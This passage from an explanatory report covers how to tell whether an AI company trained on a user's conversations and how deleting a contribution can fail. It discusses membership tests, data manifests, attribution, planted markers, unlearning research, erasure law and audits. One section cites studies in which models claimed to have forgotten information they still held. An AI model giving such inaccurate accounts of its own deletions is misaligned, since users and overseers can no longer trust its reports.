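A membership test can rarely detect one conversation among millions, because a single conversation barely changes the model's predictions. Suppose a test catches 5% of the conversations that a company trained on and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If the initial probability that the company trained on a conversation is 10%, a positive result raises it to about 36%, and a negative result lowers it only to 9.6%.

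Unpublished research makes the test even harder. Thom's chats presumably resembled his published papers, so a model trained only on the papers would also predict the chats well. The test depends on wording, which de-identification can change before training. The most capable tests also need token probabilities, which Thom can't get for an internal OpenAI model.

A year of drafts would give a stronger signal than one chat. But even a convincing positive test would show only that the company had trained on the text, not that the text had helped with the disputed result. An investigator would need the company's records or an experiment to find that out.

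### Records that would separate the explanations

Access logs are the best evidence of whether staff or a retrieval system accessed a user's conversations. A useful log records who opened a conversation, when, with what tool and for what stated purpose, and it covers contractors and automated agents. A log showing that nobody opened Thom's chats before the proof appeared largely rules out direct reading, though it wouldn't show whether someone had described the chats in person.

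If a user's work may have reached someone else through a rumor, the evidence is in emails, chat messages and the instructions given to the agents. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all the prompts it had used for Navier–Stokes. The offer was useful because the timestamped prompts would show whether someone had suggested adding a force before the agents chose to do so, although they wouldn't show what the model had already learned in training.

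That requires a provenance record for the training data, often called a manifest. For each item, it should list:

- the product it came from and the date of collection
- the user's training setting on that date
- every later change, such as summarizing or de-identification
- the datasets that included it
- the training runs that used those datasets, and the models that resulted

With this record, OpenAI could answer Thom's first question by searching for anything derived from his account before June 29, then checking whether it went into the model behind the proof. Dates alone may be enough to answer it. A conversation from August can't have affected a model through training if the company finished collecting that model's data in May. OpenAI's internal model is a harder case because its training began on August 28 and was still running while the agents worked.

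De-identification can break this chain. If a company strips the account name from a conversation and keeps no link between the two, it protects the user from curious staff but can no longer tell whether that user's work went into a model. This may be why OpenAI's first statement was hedged, though OpenAI hasn't said so.

As a compromise, the operator can replace the account name with a code calculated from the name and a secret key, and give the key to someone outside the training team. When a user asks for a search, the keyholder recalculates the code and looks for it in the manifest. The data is then no longer fully anonymous, because whoever holds the key can connect it to a person. The search should also compare the content of the disputed work with the training data, in case someone else uploaded it.

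### Training a model without the data

A manifest shows whether training included a conversation, but not whether the conversation affected the model. The direct way to find out is to compare two otherwise identical models, one trained with the disputed material and one without it, as in the definition of counterfactual memorization. Here the comparison measures how often each model reaches the result.

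This takes a lot of compute for a large model. If one model succeeded 30% of the time and the other 20%, an investigator would need about 290 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI reports that its agents used about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, so 580 attempts on that scale would use about 75 trillion tokens.

The investigator could run a smaller experiment by repeating only the last stage of training, with and without the drafts, and asking each resulting model a thousand times for a plan to attack the problem. If the model trained on the drafts produces the pair's approach much more often, the drafts probably mattered. The investigator would need to train several models each way, because two training runs on the same data also differ by chance.

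Data attribution tries to estimate the effect without retraining. One method uses the gradients from training. For a single training step,

change in the error on an answer ≈ −step size × (gradient for the conversation · gradient for the answer)

The dot means multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding the results. If the total is positive, training on the conversation made the answer more likely. The investigator adds these effects over every step that used the conversation, which requires copies of the model saved during training.

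The result is an approximation, and it becomes less reliable as later training changes the weights again. Dividing credit between sources that say the same thing is also difficult. In Thom's case, the 2019 paper and the ChatGPT conversations might both score highly, though the paper alone could have been enough.

### Planting a marker beforehand

A user can prepare for a dispute by putting a harmless, distinctive detail into private drafts, as mapmakers used to do with invented streets. A mathematician could give a minor lemma a made-up name, and a biologist could use an arbitrary label for a sample. If the lemma's name later appears in a company's proof, it is unlikely to be a coincidence.

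Markers can also improve a membership test. The user makes a list of 1,000 equally plausible names, picks one at random, and uses only that one in the drafts. Later, an auditor measures the probability the model assigns to each name. If training never included the drafts, the planted name has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the highest probability. The auditor needs access to the model's token probabilities but doesn't need to know how the company built the model.

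Before any dispute, the user should give someone independent the list of possible markers and the one chosen. Otherwise, a company could reasonably suspect that the user chose the marker afterwards. A missing marker is only weak evidence that the work didn't reach someone else, because the company may have rewritten the text or the model may have learned the idea without the name. Markers should be labels rather than false claims, since a planted error could mislead a coauthor who reads the draft.

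Some scientists remove identifying details from their work before sharing it with AI. Zhang Jiaxin describes how Sandra Laurentino, a reproductive epigeneticist at the University of Münster, now uses AI only to check code for errors, and first replaces the names of variables and parameters with generic labels. This reveals less about her experiments but also removes the details that would make a leak easy to trace. Preventing a leak is probably more useful than being able to trace one.

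### Why the investigator should be an outsider

In all three disputes, the company that held the records also announced the result. Axios asks whether AI labs are competing with their own customers. Even an honest company has a reason to stop looking once it finds a reassuring answer, and an outsider can't tell how carefully it searched.

The users can't investigate this themselves because they would have to see other people's conversations and the company's training methods. They also may not want to give a rival the rest of their unpublished work to search for matches. An outside auditor could receive the drafts from one side and the records from the other, then publish only the answers to agreed questions. For Thom, one question might be "Did any dataset used for this model contain material derived from these conversations, in any form?"

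Even a company's ability to search its own records can be disputed. In July 2026, *The New York Times* and other publishers in a copyright lawsuit over news articles asked a federal judge to penalize OpenAI for allegedly withholding evidence. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) quotes a lawyer alleging that the company had misrepresented for two years its ability to search its training data and logs. The publishers also accuse OpenAI of deleting ChatGPT conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. These are one side's claims, and the case is about copyright rather than private chats.

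An auditor can guard against such disputes by having the company preserve the relevant logs, datasets and saved models as soon as someone raises a credible question, because routine deletion can destroy them within weeks. The auditor can also test the search tool by picking 100 conversations that the company is known to have trained on, rewriting some of them as the company's de-identification system would, and counting how many the tool finds. An empty search for Thom's chats is useful evidence that the company didn't train on them if the tool finds 95 of the 100, but very weak evidence if it finds only 20.

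### Credit for an idea typed into an assistant

Some errors of credit can be corrected without looking at private chats, because they don't depend on how an idea travelled. In its first public announcement of the non-sofic result, OpenAI described a decade with "no progress", although the proof relied on Kun and Thom's 2019 paper. Thom complained, Sellke largely agreed, and OpenAI changed the text. OpenAI also made a correction after the Navier–Stokes announcement, recognizing that Buckmaster and Alpöge had been first to prove blowup for the Euler equations with a force.

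Unpublished ideas are harder to credit because there is nothing to cite. De-identification makes this worse because, as Thom points out, it may remove the contributor's name but leave the idea intact. If his conversations had helped and the company had kept no link to his account, it couldn't have credited him.

Pennock (2026) argues in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that an AI agent can't be an author because nobody can hold it morally responsible, and that the people who use it must oversee its work, disclose what it contributed, and respond to questions from other scientists and the public. By that standard, a company that publishes its agents' proof must answer both of Thom's questions. Disclosure should probably also include what the model learned from, although Pennock doesn't argue for this.

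Some researchers are already taking their own precautions. Samuel Mehr, who studies auditory cognition at the University of Auckland, has forbidden students in his lab to upload protected information to commercial language models. Help Net Security's *AI prompt confidentiality and false citations worry researchers* describes a study of 15 researchers in which two raised concerns about the confidentiality of their prompts, and one feared that training could leak a research question. The sample is too small to show how common the worry is, but a scientist who stops using an assistant for new ideas loses its help when it might be most useful.

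A researcher who uses a persistent AI assistant can at least keep a dated copy of each conversation, a record of the privacy settings at the time, and drafts stored somewhere that proves when they existed. These records can establish who had the idea first, but not whether anyone took it.

The employee's position is much better if the badge-log check went into the company's own shared memory. Suppose a colleague presents the check at a meeting in June. The memory's records can show that the entry came from the employee's session in March, and whether the colleague's assistant retrieved it before the meeting. If it did, the colleague may not have known that the idea came from a coworker, because the assistant offered it without a name. The company can add the employee's name to the entry the same day, and the colleague can credit the employee on the slides.

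## Deleting contributions and holding the operator to account

Suppose the payroll fix has been in the shared memory for a month when the employee asks the assistant to forget everything they said about their overtime. By then, there may be copies of the conversation in eight places.

| Copy | What removes it | How it can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Chat log | Deleting the conversation | A court orders the company to keep it |
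| The employee's own memory | Deleting every note about the overtime | The assistant changes one note and misses another |
| Shared entries | Deleting or rewriting each entry that drew on the conversation | The entry has no record of its sources |
| Summaries | Writing them again without the conversation | Later summaries drew on earlier ones |
| Search index | Deleting the embedding along with the text | The index marks the embedding as deleted but keeps it |
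| Backups | Letting them expire, or destroying the key that decrypts them | Staff restore an old backup and the entry comes back |
| Training sets | Removing the conversation and anything made from it | De-identification broke the link to the account |
| Model weights | Retraining, or an approximation of it | Deleting the other copies leaves the weights unchanged |

An assistant's statement that it has forgotten something is weak evidence that it has. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, found that current models failed to delete information even when they claimed to have forgotten it. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) tested requests that users made in ordinary conversation and found that one system could overwrite a stored note but had no means of deleting it. A program should therefore carry out the deletion and report which copies it removed.

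The employee may also want to delete less than the request suggests. The steps for correcting the form don't identify anyone, so the assistant could ask whether to delete those too or only the story behind them.

### Copies that outlive the original message

Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, measured how often a deleted secret could still be recovered from an agent's memory. They hid invented codes such as "XQ7-VIOLET-3829" in 50 chat histories, deleted the codes in different ways, and tried to get the agent to reveal them. The table shows how often they succeeded with Gemma 3 12B, depending on what the agent's memory held.

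| What the operator deleted | Full messages | Key facts | One-sentence summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79% | 21% | 19% |
| The original message only | 0% | 21% | 19% |
| The original and all derived copies | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Summarizing removed most of the codes by accident, but deleting the original message did not remove those that remained. GPT-4o-mini's result with key facts was similar, at 20% before the deletion and 22% after. Rewriting the summary from the cleaned conversation, deleting the summary, and redacting the code worked equally well.

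A leak rate of about 6% could still produce no leaks in fifty histories. The researchers also looked only for exact copies of a code, so their test would miss a summary that turns "eleven weeks of overtime" into "a long-running pay dispute".

Copies also remain in files that the assistant never searches. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) found that when one version of the memory tool Mem0 deleted a memory, it wrote the old text to a history table. In the paper's tests, a thief with every file and the system's current keys could read 70 of 71 secrets after ordinary deletion. Encrypting each memory under its own key and destroying the deleted message's key still left 67 readable, because summaries of that message had their own keys.

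The remedy is to calculate each memory's key from the keys of everything the model had in its prompt when it wrote that memory. Destroying a message's key then makes everything derived from that message unreadable, including copies in old backups, without the system having to find them. The thief recovered none of the 71 secrets. The method can't help if someone copied the keys before the deletion or if the user repeated the secret in another message, and it doesn't cover model weights.

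It also deletes a lot of harmless material, because a summary becomes unreadable if any one of its sources goes. If users delete a random share p of all messages, and a summary drew on f messages, then

chance that the summary survives ≈ (1 − p)^f

If 1% of messages are deleted, a summary of 130 messages has a 27% chance of surviving, and a note drawn from four messages has a 96% chance. Measured losses were close to these predictions: forgetting 1% of messages erased 73.0% of derived memories when the model summarized whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it worked from four messages at a time. Answers to questions were also better with the four-message notes, so the operator gives up little by keeping notes small.

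In a shared pool, these losses affect other people. If the assistant merged ten employees' experiences into one entry about the payroll form, one employee's deletion request would remove the entry for everyone until the system rebuilt it from the other nine. When someone deletes a record that a shared skill cites, one of the products Lin and colleagues describe sensibly withdraws the skill from search until it is repaired.

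### Secrets that other messages imply

Even deleting a message and every copy of it may not be enough to hide what it said. Suppose the employee deletes the message that mentions epilepsy but leaves a request for a neurologist's letter, a question about giving up driving, and an exemption from night shifts. Anyone who reads all three can guess the diagnosis.

In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) built 456 such secrets into long artificial conversations and deleted every message that stated them. Across five memory designs and four models, 85% to 99% of the secrets could still be worked out from the remaining messages. After a model chose ten more messages to delete, 39% to 76% could still be worked out, although deleting three well-chosen messages would have been enough on average. The search that supplied the candidates for deletion often missed the revealing messages because they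 shared no words with the request.

The researchers designed every secret to be inferable, so most real secrets should be easier to delete. But the study also exposed a flaw in the common practice of testing deletion only by asking the assistant questions. With one combination of system and model, the assistant answered only 17% of questions about the deleted secrets, while the same model answered 99% when the researchers gave it the surviving messages directly. A tester who saw only the first result would wrongly conclude that deletion had mostly worked.

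### Removing a conversation from a trained model

The only certain way to remove a conversation's effect on the weights is to retrain the model without it. For a large model, this is far too expensive for each request. An operator can instead leave the conversation out of the next version's training data and retire the old version, but this works only if the next version starts from weights that were never trained on the conversation. If the operator continues training the old model, as Cursor does every few hours, the conversation's effect carries over. It can also carry over if the new model is trained on the old one's answers.

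In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule and colleagues (2021) reduced the computation needed for retraining by dividing the data into portions, training a separate model on each, and combining the models' predictions. To delete a record, the operator retrains only the model trained on the portion that contained it. With 20 equal portions, deleting one record means retraining on 5% of the data.

The saving disappears as requests accumulate. Ten requests from random users affect about eight of the 20 portions on average, and a hundred affect nearly all of them. Collecting requests and processing them together, perhaps once a month, therefore takes less computation than handling each one separately. Each model also learns from less data, which tends to make it worse. For a company assistant, the operator could keep users' conversations out of the main model and train a separate adapter for each workplace,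 then delete a workplace's contribution by deleting its adapter file.

Approximate unlearning changes the finished model instead. A simple version reverses the usual training step for the text to be removed, while continuing normal training on other text:

new weights = old weights + step size × (gradient for the deleted text) − step size × (gradient for the text to keep)

Unlearning makes a model worse at predicting the deleted text, but it may not remove the information. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested unlearning methods that try to preserve the model's other abilities. The models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. This rose to 83% after the researchers rounded the weights to four bits, a routine way to make a model smaller. The methods had changed the weights so little that rounding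 undid much of the change.

Further training can also bring back removed information. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger trained "unlearned" models on some of the removed facts, and the models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the others.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes a more promising approach, which is to apply ordinary unlearning, damage the weights with noise, and then train the damaged model to imitate the unlearned one. On small language and arithmetic tasks, the removed knowledge was as hard to recover as after full retraining, and the method used 60% to 80% of the computation. That is still far too much computation for one employee's deletion request.

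These experiments removed whole topics or sets of facts, while one chat among millions leaves a much fainter trace. The attacks also needed access to the weights, which users of a hosted assistant don't have. Even so, an operator shouldn't tell the employee that unlearning has erased the conversation, only that the model is now less likely to repeat it.

### What erasure law requires of a model

The GDPR lets people have their personal data erased in several situations, such as when they withdraw consent, successfully object, or the company no longer needs the data. The company normally has a month to respond. The right belongs to the person the data is about, so the manager could ask the company to delete the employee's remarks about the payroll mistake. But the company can keep data it needs for legal claims, and the manager shouldn't be able to erase the evidence in a pay dispute.

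Nobody disputes that these rules cover chat logs, personal notes and shared entries that identify someone, but regulators disagree about model weights. In a July 2024 discussion paper, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that a language model doesn't store personal data, so a person can demand changes to what the system receives and produces, but not to the model itself. In a December 2024 opinion, the EDPB rejected this as a general rule. Under that opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of getting that data out, on purpose or by accident, is insignificant, and regulators must judge this case by case.

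California has moved toward the EDPB's position. Since January 2025, its privacy law has stated that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of producing it. But California's right to deletion covers only what a company collected from the person making the request, so it wouldn't help the manager.

The EDPB's position fits the results of membership tests better than a rule that treats all models alike, because how much those tests detect depends heavily on how the operator trained the model. But the EDPB doesn't tell companies what to do about a model's weights after a valid deletion request, and no regulator has made it standard to retrain after every deletion. In practice, companies remove the conversation from future training and filter the current model's answers.

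### When a court forbids deletion

On May 13, 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise delete. *The New York Times* and other publishers wanted the logs as possible evidence in their copyright lawsuit. Willison's *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* reports that the order applied even when a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

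According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, including temporary chats, and most developers who used OpenAI's models in their own products. It didn't cover the Enterprise and Edu plans or developers whose contracts prevented OpenAI from storing their data. For users who were covered, a deleted chat would disappear from their account but could still be in OpenAI's storage months later.

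OpenAI challenged the order, and the two sides agreed to end it. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) released the company from saving new logs as of September 26, 2025. OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts connected to websites the publishers had listed.

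OpenAI said in October 2025 that it still held data from April to September 2025, and that only a small legal and security team could open it. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the copyright case was still waiting for a ruling on its central questions in early November 2026. OpenAI has called the publishers' accusation that it destroyed evidence "blatantly false", according to World IP Review's *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*.

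An operator can't promise that it will always be able to delete data, but it can limit how it uses data it has to keep. OpenAI put the logs in a separate store that it could use only to meet legal obligations. If a court ordered the payroll company to keep the employee's chat, the company could store it the same way, and still remove the shared entry and leave the chat out of training. It should also tell the employee that a copy remains. Not storing the chat at all would have protected the employee most reliably, as it did the developers whose data OpenAI never kept.

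### Who can check the operator

The employee can't inspect the backups or the training set, so someone else has to. There are several ways to arrange this.

| Arrangement | Who can check it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Internal rules with a named owner | The company's own staff | Problems the company would rather not find |
| Published measurements | Anyone can read them, but few can repeat them | Failures the company chose not to measure |
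| Outside audit | The auditor, within the agreed access | Other systems, and changes made after the audit |
| Incident reporting | Regulators, and the public if the report is published | Failures that nobody notices |
| Orders to delete models | The regulator, often relying on company records | Copies and models that have already left the company |
| Collective bargaining | The contributors' representatives | Third parties, and records the agreement leaves closed |

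**Internal rules** work fastest, because staff can open every log and switch off a shared entry within minutes. The rules need one named owner with the authority to stop a release. Otherwise, the memory team can delete its copy of a contribution and assume the training team has deleted its own.

Published measurements are useful only if readers know what the operator tested. Lin and colleagues propose that an operator promise a limit on the chance that a probe recovers deleted content. The operator would have to set the limit before testing, list the stores and types of access the limit covers, and show that the probes could find the content before it was deleted. But an operator can meet all these conditions and still leave its backups off the list.

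An outside auditor can check that list against the real system. For example, the auditor could plant invented complaints in test accounts, have the company delete half, and look for both halves in the index, backups and training set. Zhang and colleagues found that asking an assistant about its memory gives different results from reading the memory directly, so an auditor who can only chat with the assistant is of little use. The company usually pays for the audit and negotiates its scope, so it should publish the scope with the result.

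Incident reporting reveals failures that no one thought to test for. In March 2023, a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations, and OpenAI took the service offline and published an explanation. Under the GDPR, a company normally has 72 hours to report a personal data breach to its regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. These rules work well for cross-user leakage but not for contamination, because giving a user someone else's definition of "last year" discloses no personal data, and the user may never find out. An operator should keep its own register of such cases.

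**Orders to delete models** remove the benefit of breaking the rules. In 2021, the FTC settled a case against Everalbum, a photo-storage company that it accused of keeping the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos, along with the models and algorithms it had developed using users' photos. Such an order is a much stronger deterrent than one to delete only the data, but it comes years after the harm and takes the model away from everyone who uses it. A regulator would probably hesitate to do this to an assistant with a billion users.

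Through **collective bargaining**, ten thousand employees can negotiate by threatening to withhold their conversations, which one employee can't do alone. In Germany, works councils (elected staff representatives) already have a say when an employer introduces technology that can monitor employees' behavior or performance, which would cover many workplace assistants. For consumers, EU law recognizes data cooperatives, which negotiate on their members' behalf, although members can't give up their individual rights under the GDPR. Neither kind of body represents the people its members talk about to the assistant.

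These arrangements work best together, because an auditor needs the owner's records and a works council needs the auditor's results. If an operator can afford only one outside check, that check should probably be an audit of deletion, since users can notice bad answers themselves but can't tell whether a backup has survived.

### The mathematicians' recommendations

Mathematicians have come closer than most users to speaking as a group. In September 2026, nine of them formed the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) after OpenAI approached some of them about an external advisory board. They are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions. Hairer (2026) writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that confidentiality requirements are the only limits members have accepted on what they say in public.

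The group asked mathematicians how AI laboratories should release their results and received more than 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) sets out recommendations that a clear plurality of respondents supported. Three of them bear on credit:

- The laboratory should search the literature for related ideas and cite the papers that introduced them, even if its model found the ideas independently.
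- It should publish the model's name, the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning.
- It should document how AI came to be used on each problem.

The literature search would have found Kun and Thom's 2019 paper before OpenAI announced "no progress", though such a search can't find an idea that exists only in someone's chats. The account of how AI came to be used would have put the Navier–Stokes rumor on record from the start.

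The position paper *AI and Mathematical Research*, by Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom, argues that institutions should give researchers access to AI only on terms that protect unpublished work by default. The provider could use conversations, and anything derived from them, only to deliver the service. Training, evaluation and the provider's own research would each require explicit, informed consent. The paper justifies this default well, pointing out that nobody can tell in advance which conversations will matter, so researchers can't be expected to protect only the important ones.

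Alfes and colleagues also want barriers that keep users' unpublished ideas out of a provider's own research, similar to the rules that stop brokers from trading ahead of their clients. The barriers would apply whatever technical route the information took, and outsiders could audit them. They would be hard to maintain, because a model trained on users' chats carries information from the product team to the research team even if the two teams are kept apart. A laboratory that competes with its users would have to keep their conversations out of the models it uses for research, or get their consent. One of the three writers, Andreas Thom, has his own unresolved questions for OpenAI, but the proposal would protect researchers whether or not his conversations had any influence.

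Neither document binds anyone. AGMAI had also asked laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. On October 6, OpenAI released another set of mathematical results from its internal model. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) accused the company of ignoring the group's central premise. Unlike an advisory group, which can publish its disagreement, a works council or a regulator can sometimes stop the company.

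### A record for each pooled source

Most of these checks depend on the operator knowing what it pooled and where that information went. The example record below covers two entries from the payroll conversation, with invented dates and results. It identifies the employee by a code, and someone outside the memory team holds the key. After a deletion, the operator can keep the record as proof if it removes the entry's text and anything else that would reveal what the employee said.

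| Field | Payroll fix | Badge-log check |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of content | Procedure | Original idea |
| Source | Contributor 4471, session of March 3 | Contributor 4471, session of March 3 |
| Permission | Employee approved the exact wording on March 3 | Employee approved it on April 20, with their name attached |
| Removed before sharing | Manager's name, missing overtime | Missing overtime, manager's mistake |
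| Route | Shared memory only, no training | Shared memory only, no training |
| Recipients | Employees who use this version of the form | Payroll team, excluding the employee's manager |
| Benefit test | Correct for 98 of 100 replayed requests | Too few similar requests to test |
| Leak test | No leaks in 3,000 probes | No access by the manager's account in 3,000 probes |
| Known copies | Search index, one weekly summary, backups | Search index, backups |
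| Expiry | When the company changes the form | September 30, unless the employee renews it |
| Deletion path | Delete the entry and its embedding, rewrite the summary, let backups expire within 30 days | Delete the entry and its embedding, let backups expire within 30 days |
| Last deletion test | April 2, planted entry gone from every copy after 30 days | Covered by the same test |
| Owner | Head of payroll systems | Head of payroll systems |
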